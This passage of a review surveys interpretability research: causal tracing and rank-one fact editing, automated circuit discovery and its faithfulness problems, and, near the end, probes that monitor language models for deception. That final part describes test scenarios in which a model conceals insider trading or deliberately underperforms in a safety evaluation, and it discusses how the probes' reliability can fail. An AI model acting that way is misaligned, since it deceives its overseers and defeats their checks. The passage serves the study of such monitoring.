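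Meng and colleagues repeated this at every token and layer for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

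A further experiment tested whether the MLPs processed information or merely passed it along. The researchers restored an activation as before but froze the MLPs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring them in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The early activations had evidently helped only because the middle MLPs processed them.

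From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs add remembered properties of a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention heads in higher layers copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Tracing shows which activations carry a fact on one prompt, but not which weights put it there. Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test the weights. It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value $Wk$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

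Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The researchers first compute a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging its neuron activations after 50 short random texts. They then search for a value $v_*$ which, if the MLP produced it at that token, would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages values that also change how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, they replace $W$ with

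$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added term is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. The update uses the matrix $C$, which records which keys tend to occur together in Wikipedia text, to change the values of other keys as little as possible. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ has length 1, the output for any other key $k$ changes by $(k_*^\top k)(v_* - Wk_*)$. For example, the output doesn't change if $k$ is perpendicular to $k_*$, and it changes 60% as much as the output for $k_*$ if their dot product is 0.6.

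The formula can badly damage the model when the denominator is close to zero. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for inspecting edits (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), editing GPT-2 XL to say that China is in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, about fiftyfold. Earlier work had linked such collapses to subjects that are a single token at the start of the prompt. Edits about Sri Lanka and Germany that lacked one of these two features did no such damage.

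The tracing results pointed to a middle layer as the place to edit, and Meng and colleagues checked this by trying ROME at every layer and token position. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. Edits at layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts. They took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

They tested the method on CounterFact, their own dataset of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and related prompts. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the rephrased ones. On prompts about similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the old answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this figure to 40.4%. But a ROME edit works in only one direction,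 so changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about Seattle's most famous landmark.

MEMIT, a successor by some of the same researchers, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. It also uses tracing to choose these layers.

Damai Dai and colleagues had earlier proposed a much smaller location, "knowledge neurons" in the MLPs of the older language model BERT. They identified these neurons using gradients and found that suppressing or amplifying them changed the model's factual predictions. Meng and colleagues tested an editor based on this idea in GPT-2 XL. The new answer was more probable than the old one in only 28.7% of cases after editing, compared with 22.2% without an edit. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues later found that the same procedure also identifies neurons for grammatical patterns, and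 that changing the neurons usually shifts probabilities without changing the answer.

### One fact at a time

The average tracing effect and the average success of ROME's edits both peaked in the middle layers, but this doesn't show whether tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it. Hase and colleagues noticed that in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, tracing placed many facts well outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits. Some appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, yet the edits generally worked.

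They selected 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time and recorded what fraction of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to write a false answer at layer 6, the method's default for GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers between 1 and 28. Their measure of success was the rewrite score,

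$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

Facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to rewrite there, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and rewrite score. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. It would have been positive if tracing were a good guide to where to edit. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

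These figures make the comparison look slightly more decisive than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so tracing had little variation to explain. Failures at layer 28 presumably account for much of the apparent importance of which layer is edited. However, Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, or a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

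They also considered whether rewriting a fact was the wrong task to compare with tracing. The goal of tracing is to recover the true answer from a prompt with a noisy subject, whereas the goal of ROME is to produce a false answer from a normal prompt. So they designed four variants of the task, shown here for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
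|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the noisy run more likely |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it matches tracing in its input, target and objective. The researchers ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and the other on five layers. Tracing was most informative for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it explained 3% of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained, compared with at most about 1.5% in the other experiments. The noise seems to be responsible for the gap, because changing the target answer or the direction of the change had little effect on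 the other tasks. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Knowing where a model stores a fact did not help to erase it either. This is perhaps the most surprising negative result, because we might expect the location to help with removing a fact even if it did not help with writing a different one.

### What the mismatch could mean

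One explanation is that tracing misidentifies where facts are stored. Its results are sensitive to wording. Benz and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL's recall of the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently phrased prompts and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, two phrasings gave layers 18 and 14. These are single demonstrations, not a systematic test, but they suggest that one trace may be a poor basis for choosing which weights to edit. However, the peaks might also differ because the model stores a fact in one place but uses it at different depths in different sentences.

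A more basic difficulty with using edits to judge tracing is that a successful edit may reveal little about storage. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added steering vectors there, which made its answers more truthful than the same treatment of random heads did. When they instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. If edits succeed at many places, success at one of them can't show that the model stored the behaviour there. The experiment concerns truthfulness and attention heads, not facts and MLPs, but the same doubt applies to ROME.

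Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a particular run, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights best alters the answer. They still think tracing has been useful, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The Fact Forcing result gives only a little support to the idea that tracing and editing point to different layers because they measure different things. If that were the full explanation, making the tasks nearly identical should have brought the two sets of results much closer together.

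They also suggest that an edit overrides a fact without replacing it where the model stores it. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For example, Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. They converted the residual stream into word predictions after each layer to see when an answer emerged. In the original model, a token associated with South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already in first place at layer 24. The model therefore seems to handle the inserted fact quite differently from the one it learned in training.

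It is only one fact, but overriding would explain why edits succeed so widely, and it is consistent with the view that tracing and editing test different things. An inserted fact also has an unusually clear location. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how the rank-one form of ROME's change can identify the edited layer. Facts learned in ordinary training have no comparable marker, so it is hard to test whether tracing mislocates them except in models whose training fixed the storage location in advance.

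### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but think localisation can still help with editing. They divide recall into a lookup stage, in which MLPs add a subject's properties to the residual stream, and an extraction stage, in which later components turn one of those properties into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output, such as causal tracing, may favour extraction components. Editing those components could change the answer to one kind of question while leaving the fact available for others.

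They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. Accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they edited the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they first found the components that act directly on the output, then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components. In each case they fine-tuned only the selected components, and most of the methods they compared changed the same number of parameters.

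The simplest test was to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player, then ask about it again in a multiple-choice format that training had not used.

| Components trained | Correct on the original prompt | Correct on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching (a gradient approximation to patching) | 0.0% | 76.7% |
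| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Attribution patching seems to have removed the knowledge completely on the original prompt, but the multiple-choice test shows that most of it was still accessible. However, training the whole model came fairly close to the lookup edit. The test is also flawed because every correct answer is "basketball". Guessing among four sports would give about 25%, so a score of 11% may mean that the model has learned to avoid the word.

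A second task largely avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes at random from all three sports and assigned each a wrong sport. On multiple-choice questions, models with lookup edits gave the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited with any other method in the main comparison. On CounterFact, lookup edits were also the most robust to multiple-choice questions, and did best on rephrased prompts in almost every comparison.

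To test relearning, the researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Probes trained on athletes outside the edited group could also still recover the original sport from some early layers with almost perfect accuracy after the tracing-guided edits.

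In the relearning test, training the whole model, all the MLPs or randomly chosen components gave results competitive with the lookup edits. On CounterFact, no method allowed more than 7% of the facts to return, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. The results show fairly clearly that edits guided by causal tracing were fragile in these models, but they are weaker evidence that lookup edits remove knowledge more thoroughly than unlocalised training.

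It is also unclear how far this contradicts Hase and colleagues, who found that early-to-middle MLPs were the best place to edit, regardless of what tracing showed. The lookup layers are also early MLPs. Their advantage could come from their role in recall, as Guo and colleagues believe, or partly from their depth.

### Results on newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has reproduced the basic tracing pattern in some newer models but not in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including ones that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. All four had an early site at the last token of the subject, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in models based on Qwen, attention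 in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did. A method that edits only MLPs because they mattered most in GPT-2 XL may therefore edit the wrong kind of component in Qwen-based models.

*Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose the layers for MEMIT. It found that recall in Llama-3.1-8B was concentrated in layers 2 to 8 and peaked at layer 4. Guo and colleagues identified the same range as the lookup stage for sports facts in Llama-3-8B, although their causal tracing on CounterFact had pointed to extraction layers in that model. *Moir* measured the effect only at the last token of the subject, which may explain the difference. If so, tracing can find the lookup layers, but only when researchers already know which token to examine.

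*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The effect peaked in earlier layers when a prompt stated a rule as a formula or a description, and in the middle layers when it gave a particular instance of the rule. An edit at the layer found with one form might therefore leave the other forms unchanged.

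Tracing has a mixed record as a way to choose which layers to edit in newer models. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared the layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers in a version of Gemma3 that handles both images and text. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time with tracing and 94.8% with the last three layers. Tracing had a larger advantage on a stricter test of whether edits generalised, 75.0% against 70.9%, but choosing layers separately for each input did slightly better, at 76.3%.

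*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) used a later version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. Using a single layer for all facts was usually almost as good as using the best layer for each one. The gaps were largest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical statements, where the best layer for each fact gave an accuracy of 0.89 in GPT-2 XL and 0.93 in Gemma3-12B, and the single layer gave 0.83 and 0.85. Choosing the layer by tracing gave only 0.69 and 0.68.

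This fits the finding that the choice of layer matters much more than the tracing result for a particular fact. Datta and colleagues also found that a layer chosen on one dataset generally worked well on others. But the best layer differed between models, so anyone with a new model has to search for it again.

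## Indirect object identification: circuits that depend on the prompts

A good language model continues "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The answer is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall a stored fact, as it does for the location of the Space Needle. It has to work out which name to repeat, and researchers have tried to locate the components that do this. They call the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

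### The circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, performs the task. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they divided into seven groups. They relied partly on path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as patching restricted to one path through the model. Path patching can show that one head affects the answer through another head.

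At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Two other groups detect the repeat in two steps. Previous-token heads copy the first "John" to the position of the next word, and induction heads at the second "John" attend to that copy. At the last word of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer later heads' attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Negative name movers make the copied name less likely, and backup name movers take over if a researcher removes the usual ones. Later papers often describe only two groups. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, describes name movers as getting the right answer and S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong one.

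Wang and colleagues checked the circuit for faithfulness, completeness (whether it includes everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (whether it includes anything unnecessary). The results supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

### How automated methods score connections

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work, and researchers have since automated the search. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from one component to a later one that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges in one common version of this graph, and a model with 8 billion parameters has roughly a million.

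Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose loss barely changes the model's performance on the task. It has to run the model once per edge, which is very slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all the edges at once. It needs pairs of prompts, such as the sentence about Mary and John and a corrupted version in which a third name replaces the second "John". In the form given by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

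$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and corrupted prompts, and $x_v$ is the input to $v$. $M$ measures performance, for instance the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose $u$ outputs (2, 1) on the normal prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.3, −0.5). The edge then scores 2 × 0.3 + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.6, so patching it should reduce the model's preference for "Mary" by about 0.6.

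A gradient taken at one point can be misleading, as with weight attribution scores, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and normal prompts. With either method, researchers average each edge's scores over many prompts and rank the edges. They keep the highest-ranked edges, either a fixed share of the total or as many as they need to reach a target level of faithfulness.

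Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP identified circuits better than ACDC, even though EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. They suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains. However, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that automated methods do not show what the selected components do. Averaging the scores across prompts also assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way.

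### Changing the prompts

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested that assumption. They wrote several variants of the IOI task and used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each, from 600 prompts per variant and with 5% of the model's edges. They then ran each circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and on prompts from other variants. Their measure of faithfulness was

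$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched from the corrupted prompt. If these three give 4, 2.5 and 1, the faithfulness is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The value exceeds 1 when the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does.

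The table shows how well the circuit for ordinary two-person prompts performed on the other variants. The figure in brackets is the faithfulness of the circuit found on the tested variant itself.

| Prompts tested | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with both name orders | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| "Mary and John" only | 0.40 (0.59) | 1.09 (0.96) | 0.88 (0.85) |
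| "John and Mary" only | 0.76 (0.85) | 0.93 (0.90) | 0.87 (0.99) |
| Passive ("John was given a drink by") | 0.55 (0.52) | 1.02 (1.06) | 0.90 (0.88) |
| Filler sentence about Mary in the middle | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.85 (0.84) | 0.83 (0.98) |
| Three people | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.63 (0.77) | 0.57 (0.98) |
| Letters ("Person X", "Person Y") | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.78 (0.92) |

The passive voice made almost no difference in any model, even though the missing name is then the giver's. The filler sentence made a difference only in Llama. Replacing the names with letters or adding a third person reduced faithfulness in all three models.

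A low score in one direction is hard to interpret, because the circuit for a simple variant may be only part of the circuit for a harder one. Rai and colleagues therefore put most weight on pairs of variants in which neither circuit worked properly on the other's prompts. They counted a shortfall only if it exceeded the variation they expected from the choice of test prompts. Circuits transferred in both directions in 3 of the 21 IOI comparisons, in one direction in 14 and in neither in 4. Three of these last four involved the change from names to letters, one in each model. In Qwen, for example, the letter circuit scored 0.66 on ordinary prompts, while the circuit found on ordinary prompts scored 0.93.

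The letter prompts were probably not too hard for GPT-2 small, which got 99.8% of them right. It got only 60.8% right with three people and 68.4% with the filler sentence, so those results are weaker evidence about its mechanisms. Each letter prompt ends in "Person", a word that has already appeared three times, each time followed by a letter. The model could use that pattern to find candidate answers, which it can't do in the sentence about Mary and John. So the change of format may add a sub-task rather than make the model switch to a wholly different method.

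The circuits' edges also differed. To compare two circuits, the researchers divided the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This overlap was 0.30 to 0.39 between ordinary and letter prompts, while two random circuits of the same size would have an overlap of about 0.03. But two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, so about a quarter of each circuit's edges were missing from the other. Part of the difference between variants is therefore noise in the method.

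A circuit can also have good faithfulness on a set of prompts that the model handles in different ways. In a further experiment, Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using a mixture of half IOI prompts and half prompts from an unrelated task, continuing a repeated sequence of names. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for the sequence task scored −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequences. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.63 on both. It shared 27% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 39% with the IOI circuit alone and 32% with the sequence circuit alone. It was in effect two circuits added together, which could not be inferred from its faithfulness. The pattern was the same in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine tested with plain EAP.

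They propose sorting the prompts into groups with similar edge scores before looking for circuits. For the IOI pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, this sorting separated the variants completely, though the researchers had told the algorithm how many groups to form. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

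### Differences between one discovery run and the next

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish the effect of drawing new prompts from the effect of rewording them. They trace part of the effect of new prompts to EAP-IG's scoring formula, which multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first half of the path from the corrupted prompt to the normal one, and from 3 to 4 in the second half, while the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The true effect is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2, which is larger because most of the change happened while the gradient was large.

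Their alternative, CEAP, pairs each gradient with the change at that point. They ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Seth and colleagues regard the circuits from EAP and its variants as already highly stable across samples. The circuits from two halves of one prompt variant had an overlap of 0.58, so whether they count as highly stable depends on how much agreement the user needs.

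Circuits can also change when a prompt is reworded, and a better formula does not fix this. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small and in another small model, Pythia-160M, on IOI and two other tasks. Prompts built from different sentence templates tended to produce different circuits. The clearest case was subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. The researchers doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers a whole task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tried models trained to use fewer connections, but found no strong evidence that this solved the problem.

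They are less worried by how widely a circuit's faithfulness can vary from prompt to prompt. Extreme values can come from dividing by a small number rather than from a bad circuit. If the full model scores "Mary" 4 higher than the other name and the circuit scores it 4.2 higher, the ratio is 1.05. If the figures are 0.1 and 0.3, the ratio is 3, although the circuit is off by the same 0.2.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

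All these studies judge circuits by faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether faithfulness scores at least rank circuits correctly. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, and measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the full model less often on the second set of prompts.

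The researchers first made circuits by hand, so that a search method could not be the cause of any misranking. They started with the published IOI circuit, which has 963 edges in their representation, and replaced between one edge and three quarters of the edges with edges from outside the circuit. The score misranked 6.1% of pairs of edited circuits when the excluded edges carried activations from other prompts, 24.7% when they carried average activations, and 19.5% when they carried zeros. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score agreed with the full model less often than the other circuit did, by an average of 2.8, 6.3 and 15.0 percentage points respectively.

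They then compared circuits found by four automated methods on IOI and three other language tasks. One method, Edge-SP, uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in held-out performance in brackets.

| Method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
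| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of all pairs without ties, so the score is informative, especially in the first column. The losses there are also small because many of the circuits were nearly equally good. The largest losses came from hand-edited circuits tested with zeros in place of the missing activations. These losses averaged 25.5 points on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. Someone choosing between two good EAP-IG circuits therefore risks little by following the score, but someone who tests with zeros could end up with a much worse circuit.

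Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the replaced activations. The components in a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model, and replacing that input may disturb one circuit more than another. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's activations on the excluded connections. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used to choose the activations and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections was enough, typically the connections into a single component. Because they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, the 96% shows how sensitive the ranking is to the surrounding activations, not how often a simple fix would work.

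The second test does not directly measure the mechanism either. It also replaces activations outside the circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without working in the same way. For IOI, every prompt had the names in the same order. The published circuit agreed with the full model on 99% of these prompts, but this does not show whether they would agree on prompts with letters or three people.

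### Many explanations of one small network

A language model has too many possible circuits to list, so nobody can know how many would pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

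They first ran every possible circuit in this network with everything else removed, and 85 made no errors. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found 536 on average. Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by a connection that hardly matters, so the total of more than 45,000 explanations may overstate how many are meaningfully different. But many contradict each other about what a given neuron computes.

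They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The XOR of two inputs, A and B, can be computed by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. It can also be computed by checking whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0. These formulas always give the same answer but involve different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, for example, one of the two conditions in the first formula holds, but neither condition in the second does.

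To test whether some neurons carry out a step, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both formulas passed this test perfectly, and the search found 159 ways of matching the formulas to neurons. This causal test is much stricter than probing, but it did not establish which algorithm the network used or where.

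As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

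These are still very simple tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so a circuit for it has to satisfy far fewer constraints than a language model does. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large models, but say that someone would have to show why. There is some evidence that it does. According to Rai and colleagues, Xi Chen and others found in 2026 that several circuits with few shared edges can support the same task in a language model.

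### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique as long as it is useful. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

This is convincing where the explanations agree on every input that matters. For example, the two XOR formulas give the same output for every combination of zeros and ones, so either works for predicting it. But the choice between them matters when editing a neuron, because they may imply different results for the same edit.

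Circuits in language models differ from the two formulations of mechanics because researchers know only that the circuits agree on the prompts tested. For example, Rai and colleagues compared two circuits in GPT-2 small on prompts that begin "When Mary and John". The circuit found on those prompts had a faithfulness of 0.59, and the circuit found on prompts with the names reversed had 0.55. The gap is about the size of the measurement noise, so a researcher with only these prompts would have little reason to prefer either circuit. But on the letter prompts, the first circuit scored 0.43 and the second 0.77.

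When several circuits fit about equally well, a researcher could keep them all and look for prompts on which their outputs differ. Running the full model on those prompts would show which circuits to discard.

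## Truth and deception probes under changed conditions

A truth probe estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and a deception probe estimates whether the model is trying to mislead someone. Unlike a circuit, neither has to explain how the model arrives at its answer. A company could run such a probe on every reply and have a person review the suspicious ones. But real conversations differ greatly from the examples used to train these probes, and many published probes perform poorly when the inputs change in this way.

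### Building a probe

Researchers often train truth probes on Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's collection of about 6,000 labelled sentences, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They record the activations at or near the last word, where the model has processed the whole statement.

Deception is harder to label because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the model the same true statement after two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. The method leaves out the last five tokens, so that "The blue whale is the" could still continue truthfully or falsely (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026). The remaining words are identical under both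 instructions, so any difference in their activations comes from the instruction.

Other datasets let the model write its own lies, so a response labelled as a lie may not be one. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that in one such dataset, models failed to lie in 29–41% of cases, depending on their size. One model, told to lie about which mammal builds a lodge, described beavers, the correct answer.

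Researchers usually choose a layer by comparing probes on part of the training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, though every layer from 11 to 20 was nearly perfect. There are two common ways to find a direction at that layer. The simpler one is the difference of averages that also serves as a steering vector:

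$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}.$$

The other is logistic regression, which fits $w$ and $b$ to make $1/(1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)})$ close to 1 on deceptive examples and close to 0 on honest ones. Either direction gives a score for each token, and researchers often average the scores over a reply.

Probes are usually judged by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest replies higher. To flag deceptive replies, researchers also need a threshold, which they typically set so that only 1% of ordinary chats score above it. Recall is the share of deceptive replies that score above the threshold.

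### The strongest results

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B using simple facts, then tested it in situations where the model had a reason to deceive, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly in a safety evaluation. The training data contained nothing about trading or evaluations, but Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests such as these. Bajwa and Poesio report an AUROC of 0.964 on a set of role-playing scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie.

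*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the method on the same model. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.963, and its recall was 86.7% when the threshold was set to give a 1% false alarm rate.

The recall is less reliable than the AUROC because it depends on the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the reported performance only by following Apollo's released code instead of the published description. The described method averages the token scores within each chat before finding the threshold, but the code pools the token scores from all chats and takes the 99th percentile. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that a small change, such as using a different layer, could alter recall considerably.

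Even with good recall, most of a probe's alarms may be false if deception is rare. If 1 in 1,000 replies were deceptive, a probe with the reproduced figures would catch 867 of the 1,000 deceptive replies in a million and wrongly flag 9,990 others. Only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

### Negated statements and unfamiliar scenarios

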